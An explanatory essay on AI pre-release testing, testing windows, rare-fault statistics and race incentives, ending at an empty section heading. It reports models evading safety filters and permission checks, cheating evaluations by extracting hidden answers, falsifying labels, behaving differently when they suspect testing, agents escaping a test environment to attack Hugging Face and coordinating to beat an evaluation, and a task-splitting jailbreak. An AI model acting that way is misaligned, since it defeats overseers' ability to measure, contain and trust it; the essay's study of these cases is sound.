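# Why AI developers have little incentive to test longer before release, and the case for governments to require it

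## What testing before release involves and who decides when a model ships

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. Only a few companies train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each largely decides for itself when a model is ready for customers. Before release, the company's staff, usually with some outsiders, test the model by measuring what it can do and trying to make it cause harm, and they fix some of the faults they find. This work takes time, during which a competitor can release first.

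That makes testing a matter of incentives as well as engineering. If developers don't have enough reason of their own to test a model properly and wait for the results, someone else would have to provide one, and in early 2026 the law did little to provide it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies, found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

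### From training to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, along with a system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a release. The *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 200 pages and covers two products made from one model. Fable 5.1 is for the general public and has filters that block dangerous work in biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access to it.

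Testing began before training ended. Anthropic saves snapshots, which are copies of the model at successive points in training, and tests several of them. It also keeps a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Testers need that version because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. The drawback of testing during training is that some of the published results describe an earlier snapshot than the one customers received.

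An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one evaluation, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and told it to build a working attack from them. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defenses, so the result reflects the model's skill better than it reflects the danger to real Firefox users.

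Scores like this make models easy to compare, but they are less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to ship. Anthropic had set 0.80 as the score worth noting on two long virology exercises, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The company still found it hard to say whether the model could seriously help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and chose to treat it as if it could. To judge whether the model could automate AI research, Anthropic relied mostly on what its own researchers noticed while working with it. It skipped its older automated tests because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

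In red teaming, testers try to make a model do harm or to break its safeguards, so that the developer can fix the faults. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biological and chemical defense worked with a helpful-only snapshot to plan catastrophic attacks, then rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. The panels were small, so the results depend a good deal on who was chosen for them.

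While these tests ran, Anthropic's staff were already using the model for research and engineering. A developer's use of a model inside the company, often before release, is called internal deployment. It serves as a further test. By monitoring staff use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety filters and broken permission checks, though it puts such cases at under 0.01% of monitored outputs. Internal deployment also exposes the company to the model's flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 24-hour review, the company's first of this kind, held before it opened that model to staff on February 24, 2026, because it feared damage to its internal systems. Some models are only used internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers two that the company had no plans to release.

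Staff addressed Fable 5.1's most dangerous skills largely by improving the filters around the model. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything related to hacking to a second model, which helps determine whether to block it. Staff trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges and kept adding attacks that automated red teamers had generated. They then retested by giving an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the protected model to reach a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5 had.

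Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 with other faults, which it judged acceptable and published the same day. It reports that the model was less honest under pressure than the company's recent models and gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often.

### What each kind of tester sees

Company staff have the most access to a model, including its internals, every snapshot, the training record and the logs of internal use. They ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1, but they also work for the company that wants to sell it.

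Contracted testers usually get a narrower job. Anthropic engaged Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards with more than 6,500 requests. According to Anthropic, the testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the critical steps.

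METR, a research nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, evaluated Mythos 5.1 without pay. It had 10 business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface and could see the model's written reasoning (METR, 2026). It also had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR did not set out to check whether Anthropic had kept to its own safety thresholds, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

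Developers sometimes give evaluators deeper access than this, but on their own terms. METR's evaluators saw far more internal information for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of its own risks. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but did not use it. Outside readers can learn a lot from such work, but they have to take part of it on trust.

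The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of the official government testing. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and works through agreements with developers. Government institutes like these can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that private testers mostly lack. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organizations, for tests on hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control.

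Outside testers' access can depend on the developer's consent. Anthropic declined to give AISI Mythos 5.1 before release, though it gave the model to similar US organizations, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time the institute had not received an Anthropic model before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays that the decision caused concern within the British government, but the institute could do little beyond expressing concern. The exclusion seems to have been short, since the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, has a section on AISI's testing, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's (2026) review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

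Everyone else has to wait for the release, and even then some of their test questions may not reach the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because its filters blocked some test questions and sent others to a weaker model.

The testing window is the time outsiders have to test a model, from the day they receive it to the day it is released. METR (2026) dated its observations on an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to September 23, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9, so the window was at least 47 days.

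### Who can stop a release

According to the Mythos Preview card, specialists at Anthropic write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about risk. Outside testers contribute evidence to the launch decision but have no vote in it.

The thresholds that guide the decision leave wide room for judgment. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, calls the marginal risk assessments "a function of vibes" but thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. His exception in November 2026 was Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its line for automated AI research. For the previous version, Anthropic had described that line in terms of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Mowshowitz points to METR's estimate of a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. The two figures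 may not measure quite the same thing, but Anthropic, which wanted to release the model, was also the one that decided whether it had crossed the line.

Developers sometimes delay or limit a release. Nine of the twelve company safety policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) set conditions for halting one. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It gave the model to a few partners that maintain important software, to use for defense. This was the first step of a staged release, in which a few approved users get a capability before everyone else. The public version of the next generation, Fable 5, came with filters. Yet Anthropic states in a footnote that its safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview.

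A government with the right legal power can overrule a developer's decision to release a model. A US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after their release. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, dates the suspension to June 12, 2026. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the directive barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, and the company shut them down for every user worldwide to be sure of complying.

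### Why an open-weight release is final

That shutdown was possible because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on computers under Anthropic's control. Users sent in text and got text back. A developer in this position can add a filter, close an account or switch the model off.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model this way in January 2025. If a developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can replace the original file with a better one, but the copies already on other people's hardware keep working, and their owners can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests.

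Releasing a model's weights would also make filters like those on Fable 5.1 ineffective. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in Anthropic's safeguards, so anyone who downloaded the public model would also have the restricted one. For an open-weight model, testing before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

### Testing, waiting and slowing down

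Calls for more caution tend to conflate testing models, delaying their release, and developing them more slowly. A law could require any one of these without the others.

A rule that requires tests specifies what a developer must examine, but not necessarily for how long. A company could finish in days if automated evaluations are enough to comply, but it might need months if the rule requires trials with human experts. A duty to test also doesn't stop a developer from releasing a model after a bad result, unless the law also prohibits it.

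A minimum testing window guarantees time for testing, but not that the developer or its testers will use it well. It also slows progress less than one might expect. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 69 days apart. If a rule had delayed each release by 60 days, they would have come out on October 31 and January 8, still 69 days apart. Customers would have got each model later, but Anthropic's staff would have kept using it and training the next one. As a side effect, later revenue and customer feedback might slow development a little.

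Slowing development means limiting the training itself, for instance by capping computing power or how fast capabilities may grow. Such a limit would cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. It would not by itself require anyone to test them, though it could help test developers catch up. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to find one by testing alone. More time before release would have helped METR only if it was enough to write those extra tasks.

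## How long models are tested, and what more time would find

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, but two years later it gave people testing its o3 model less than a week. These figures come from the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), which drew on accounts from eight people who had tested OpenAI's models as staff or outsiders. "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," one o3 tester said, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

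Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, so a one-week test would presumably have missed them. This is direct evidence for longer testing, but it is limited, because Windows Central traces it to one unnamed person. The testers were also still developing methods that later testers could reuse, so the same discovery might take days now.

### The record since GPT-4

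Windows Central reported that OpenAI was already rushing in 2024, when it invited people to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests. Since early 2025, most of the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed have lasted between a few days and two weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects several of them from system cards and evaluators' reports. More recently, Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the shortest periods disclosed.

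| Model and release date | Tester | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outsiders | Six months | TechBriefly |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outsiders | Under a week | TechBriefly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Seven days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
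| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | Apollo Research |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR | At least 47 days | METR and Anthropic |

These figures are only roughly comparable. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on its evaluations, while AISI's seven days are the time between receiving an early version of Sonnet 4.5 and the model's launch. METR may not have worked on Mythos 5.2 for its entire window. Still, testing times had dropped from months to days or weeks by early 2025, and the table doesn't show a steady decline after that.

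Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*).

Developers answer that automation lets them test more in less time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent. Its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehavior about half as often as the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had other AI models attack Astra's safeguards. No human team could do this much in a week, so counting days understates how much testing modern models get. But six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

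### What testers lack besides time

According to Axios, outside researchers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on how many requests it accepts, and they hit the cap before they can run a large evaluation. They can run more tests only if the developer gives them more time or raises the cap.

Data-retention rules can also limit testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators could use Claude Fable 5 only if they let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and that some withheld their private test questions for that reason. Evaluators keep these questions private because a model that has seen them in training can score well without having the skill they test.

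Testers may also have too little time with the version that will be released. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI worked on a weakness in the safeguards against misuse for hacking, and it says that outside red teamers it had engaged confirmed the fix. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim. AISI would probably have learned more about the fix from a few days with the final version than from a month with an earlier one.

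Good tests have become expensive too. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that the company would have to buy information about such flaws for as much as 50,000 to 100,000 dollars each, on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

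Even a test that testers have the resources to run may not give a usable result. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

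METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

Outside testers also depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side." Chan sees the short testing windows and limited access as results of this dependence. For example, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions or their tone as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

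### How many sessions it takes to see a rare fault

Suppose that a model does something harmful once in every 100,000 sessions, where a session is one conversation or one task. If $p$ is the chance of the fault in a single session and the sessions are independent, the chance that $n$ sessions all go well is $(1-p)^n$. The chance that testers see the fault at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

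Suppose a fault occurs about once in 100,000 sessions, and a team can run and check 4,000 sessions a day. In five days the team gets through 20,000 sessions and has an 18% chance of seeing the fault, so it would most likely approve the model without seeing it. In 60 days it gets through 240,000, and the chance rises to 91%. If customers then start 10 million sessions a day, the fault occurs about 100 times daily, and customers would run into it within the first hour.

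Testers usually face the reverse question of how common a fault could still be when they have seen none. They can answer it by finding the fault rate $p$ at which $n$ sessions would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 20,000 clean sessions, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is about 1 in 6,700, which still allows up to 1,500 faults a day at 10 million sessions a day. After 240,000 clean sessions, the bound is 1 in 80,000, or 125 faults a day.

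Extra time therefore helps most in finding moderately rare faults. Testers will find common ones without it. For example, AISI tested models' hacking skills after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the usual safeguards. Of 122 runs, 10 included unauthorized actions, most of them by Mythos 5, and in one case an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project, as Ticong recounts. At that rate, 30 runs have a better than 90% chance of including at least one unauthorized action.

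The extra 55 days would give the team a good chance of catching faults that occur between roughly once in 6,700 and once in 80,000 sessions. They would still not be enough to rule out extremely rare faults. To show that a fault would occur less than once a day across 10 million daily sessions, the team would need 30 million clean sessions, which would take more than 20 years.

Whether finding more faults justifies delaying a release depends on how serious the faults are. If a hosted model gives wrong refund advice 100 times a day, customers will complain and the developer can fix it within the week. But even one case of a model giving serious help with a biological weapon might be too many. Developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, so even moderate faults justify more testing.

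### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that sessions are independent, which is rarely true in real tests. Twenty thousand sessions might consist of 200 prompts run 100 times each. If each prompt either always triggers the fault or never does, the repeats add no information, and the testers have run only 200 trials. A clean result then shows only that the fault affects less than about 1.5% of prompts like these. Customers will also use the model in ways no tester thought of, and the fault may be more common in those uses.

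Red teamers can exploit this lack of randomness by looking for conditions that make a fault more likely. If they find conditions under which it occurs once in 1,000 sessions, they have a 95% chance of seeing it in 3,000 sessions, which our imagined team could run in a day. Skilled attackers can therefore find faults in hours that random sampling would miss for months, although they have to work out separately how often ordinary users will meet those conditions.

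Someone also has to recognize the fault. If an automated grader catches only one occurrence in five, the chance of detecting the fault in 240,000 sessions falls from 91% to 38%. If nobody has thought to look for that type of behavior, the chance may be close to zero however long the testing lasts. The late discoveries about GPT-4 may have been of this sort. People who spend months with a model notice odd behavior and start looking for it, which is hard to plan for in a week of testing.

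A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is a harder problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might act more honestly or cooperatively if it infers that it must look safe to be released. In the extreme case, a model misbehaves only when it is sure it is not being tested, and the fault will not show up in 20,000 test sessions or in 240,000.

Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41–51% of samples it also wrote in its reasoning that it might be in an evaluation. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In January 2026, according to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo had also given Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested as a reason it could not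 properly assess that model's alignment.

Apollo also recorded a fall in how often models voiced awareness of being tested, from 43% of samples for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. The drop is good news only if the model suspects tests less often, and it may just mention its suspicions less. METR reasoned similarly about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. It found the open misbehavior somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks settling this takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't provide. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should be able to study what happens inside a model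 as well as what it writes.

### When more computing can replace more days

If a program can both run a test and grade it, the number of days available for testing hardly matters. A team that needs 240,000 sessions can run them in five days instead of 60 by using twelve times as many machines at once, for about the same total computing cost. For this kind of test, the developers' argument about automation is right, and a law requiring 60 days would mostly add waiting. Outside testers whose rate of access is capped can't speed up their work this way unless the developer allows it.

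Other work has to happen in sequence. Testers find a way past a safeguard, the developer repairs it, and the testers try again. According to Ticong, Anthropic worked this way in 2025, when it gave government researchers early versions of its safeguards and changed its defenses in response to what they found. More machines can speed up each round of attacks, but people still have to understand the result and decide what to change. More computing can also only partly shorten the time it takes to recruit experts for a trial or write a new benchmark, though AI models are getting better at helping with the benchmark.

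Checking the results also takes time. OpenAI released Astra and its system card on September 3. On September 9 it rewrote part of the section on whether the model reasons about how it will be graded, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. On September 22 it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark after finding it had set up the evaluation incorrectly. None of these changes seems to have altered the case for release, but they suggest that staff were still checking the evidence weeks after the decision it was meant to inform.

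### How testers can miss a dangerous capability

Testers want to know what a model is able to do, as well as how it tends to behave. They can underestimate its abilities if none of their tests is hard enough. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically. It puts all dangerous capabilities on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples. An AI system's true level of danger, $y_t$, rises as developers improve their models. Each test probes one level on the scale. The testers' estimate, $\hat{y}$, is the highest level at which a test detects danger, so it can be too low but never too high.

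How far they fall short depends on what Bova and colleagues call test sensitivity, $r(y)$, which is the rate at which the available tests detect danger at level $y$. The probability that the estimate comes out no higher than $\hat{y}$ is

$$F(\hat{y}) = \exp\left(-\int_{\hat{y}}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests between $\hat{y}$ and the true level. The larger that total, the lower the chance that all of those tests miss. The same logic applies to rare faults, where the chance of $n$ clean sessions is close to $e^{-pn}$.

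Suppose a developer or a government wants to act once a model passes level 5. Bova and colleagues compare strong testing with testing that is a quarter as sensitive; their results correspond to sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. If sensitivity is the same at every level, the weaker testers still do fairly well. The chance that they haven't noticed the crossing by the time models reach level 10 is $e^{-0.5 \times 5}$, or about 8%. When they do notice, it is on average 1.5 steps of AI progress after the crossing, compared with 0.5 steps for the stronger testers.

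In the next example, sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to design tests for more dangerous models. The weaker testers' chance of missing the crossing altogether is now $e^{-(0.5 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4)}$, or about 41%. The stronger testers' chance is about 9%. If the threshold is well above the level where good tests end, both groups miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

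Bova and colleagues stress that the numbers are only illustrations. Real dangers don't line up on one scale, and real tests sometimes give false alarms, which the model assumes never happen. The model also measures delay in steps of AI progress, so a regulator can't use it to decide how many days of testing to require. It suggests that testers should use extra time to write tests for levels just above those they already cover. This can greatly reduce the chance of missing a danger, whereas rerunning existing tests adds little. METR lacked such tests for Mythos 5 and could not find its upper limit with the tasks it had.

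Bova and colleagues also list reasons why testing stays weak. Competition leads developers to put resources into getting capabilities to market, so nobody builds the harder tests. People also dismiss the first warnings as false alarms and put their effort into justifying the dismissal, a kind of motivated reasoning that the researchers consider common when a deadline is close.

### A breach during testing, and the warnings before it

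In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and other organizations. OpenAI (2026) announced a review on July 21 and later engaged METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to study the models' behavior. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that about 700 agents, which are copies of a model working on their own, had attacked the company directly over six days. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two. About 1,200 agents had also traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

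More days of testing before release would not have prevented this. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during an evaluation. Each additional test of a dangerous model is another chance for something to go wrong unless the developer contains and monitors the model well. This is one reason some evaluators, including Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, want outside testing to begin during training.

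Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures. The *New York Times*, which viewed messages from the exchange, reported this on September 29, 2026, and Business Standard carries the article as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Staff had similar concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

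OpenAI disputes that it neglects such warnings. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the *Times* report by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. He also said OpenAI had slowed some development and needed to improve faster.

It is hard to know whether closer monitoring would have stopped the attack. But the executives' reported answer is unusually direct evidence that a release date affected how carefully a developer ran its tests. Most evidence on testing windows shows that they were short, but not why.

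OpenAI changed its practices after the breach. It paused some training, according to Fortune (2026). The Astra card describes stricter isolation, monitoring of all the models' tool use, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI released Astra 44 days after announcing the review.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigation of the breach, relied on three people who spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They depended on what the company and its staff would show them, and one of those staff members later linked losing a job to this work.

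On October 9, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It gave no further details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, also gives the researchers' account. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes the company fired the three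 for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public record doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have good reason to punish leaks, even by people who mean well, and OpenAI may know things that it cannot publish. The researchers also wrote in their letter that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could be true whichever account is right. If it is, evaluators who get only a few days with a model will also learn less from the people who know it best.

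## Why competing developers cut testing short

Suppose two labs are about to release rival models and compete for a prize of 100. If they test for the same amount of time, each gets 50. If one tests for less time, it releases first and takes 80, leaving 20 for the other. A lab that tests for a long time has a 2% risk of causing a serious accident, and one that tests briefly has a 12% risk. For simplicity, add the two labs' risks. An accident at either lab costs each lab 100, because customers and governments turn against the whole industry, and it costs everyone else 900.

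If both labs test for a long time, the total risk is 4%. Each expects to lose 4 to accidents and ends up with 50 − 4 = 46. If only one cuts its testing short, the risk rises to 14%, so that lab gets 80 − 14 = 66 and the other gets 20 − 14 = 6. If both cut testing short, the risk is 24% and each gets 50 − 24 = 26.

| Testing | Accident risk | Lab A gets | Lab B gets | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
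| Both long | 4% | 46 | 46 | 36 |
| A short, B long | 14% | 66 | 6 | 126 |
| A long, B short | 14% | 6 | 66 | 126 |
| Both short | 24% | 26 | 26 | 216 |

Lab A gains by cutting testing short whatever Lab B does. Cutting raises A's payoff from 46 to 66 if B tests for a long time, and from 6 to 26 if B also cuts. Lab B faces the same choice, so both cut and each gets 26, although each would have got 46 if both had tested for a long time. Neither lab can do better by changing only its own choice, because going back to long testing would lower its payoff from 26 to 6. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium and the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The expected loss to outsiders, who had no part in the decision, rises from 36 to 216.

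### The contest and the externality

When Lab A cuts its testing to compete for first place, it takes 30 of the prize from Lab B. The total prize is still 100, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from this contest.

Lab A also adds 10 percentage points of accident risk, which costs Lab A 10, Lab B 10 and outsiders 90. Lab A has a financial reason to count only its own 10. The other 100 is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

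Removing either force would be enough to restore long testing in this example. If customers split evenly no matter which lab released first, Lab A would gain nothing by cutting testing short and would lose 10. If Lab A had to bear the full cost of 110, it wouldn't cut testing short for a gain of 30. But if it counted only its own loss and its rival's, a total of 20, it still would. Some of the models below include only harm to rival labs in the externality, not harm to outsiders.

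Competition and harm to outsiders can each cause problems without the other. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a winner-take-most contest in which AI firms invest too much relative to what society gets back, even without any accident risk. Ending the race would not guarantee enough testing, because a lab with no rivals might still test too little. If long testing cost the lab 15 in delayed sales, cutting it would save the lab 15 and add only 10 to its expected accident losses, while adding 90 to the expected losses of outsiders.

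The labs can do better if they expect to compete repeatedly. Suppose they release one model after another, and each would respond to a short test by the other by testing briefly from then on. A lab that cuts testing short then gains 20 once but loses 20 in every later round. If the labs care about each round at least half as much as the one before, both can keep running long tests. This only works if each can see how long the other really tested.

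### Why a crowded race is more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, wrote an early and much-cited model of such a race, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate it with four quantities:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
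- $c_i$ is team $i$'s capability, which is random and lies between 0 and a maximum $\mu$.
- $s_i$ is the level of safety the team chooses, between 0 and 1.
- $e$ is enmity, which is how much teams mind losing to each other, also between 0 and 1.

Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, $c_i - s_i$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing to a team that avoids disaster is worth $1-e$, so at $e=1$ teams consider losing as bad as a disaster.

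Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the runner-up by $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$. That is worth doing if $s-\Delta$ is more than $(1-e)s$, which is what it expects if it loses. The leader can therefore be as safe as

$$s_{\text{top}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they crowd the field, which tends to shrink the gap between the best two. With $e=1$ and $\mu=1$, the average risk of disaster is $1-1/(n+1)$, or 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five. If $\mu$ is 4, so that capability matters more relative to safety, the risks are 23%, 32% and 45%. Halving enmity also helps. With two teams and $\mu=1$, it lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. These numbers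 illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

Models differ on whether more competitors make a race riskier. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players compete through an activity that endangers all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the group less reckless. In a 2026 model that Polborn co-wrote, described below, more firms make the race riskier. The case for worrying about a second competitor therefore looks stronger than the case for worrying about additional ones.

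Economists also disagree about whether rivals should know each other's progress. *Racing to the precipice* finds that information increases the risks, a result it calls surprising. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) concludes that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Rivals that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win, but those that learn they are far apart compete less.

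Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made the argument without equations in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while working at OpenAI. They count testing and a willingness to delay release as part of responsible development, which they describe as a collective-action problem: companies would prefer that everyone take care, but each is tempted not to. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond roughly to payoffs in the two-lab example. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they gain a lot when all of them cooperate, lose a lot when none does, lose little when they take care and a rival cheats (40 in the example), and gain little by cheating when a rival takes care (20).

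This suggests many ways to help besides a testing law, such as shared research or outside oversight that lets companies check on each other. A testing law would remove the tempting option of cutting testing short. In the example, requiring both labs to test for a long time would raise each lab's payoff from 26 to 46.

### Racing when nobody expects to gain

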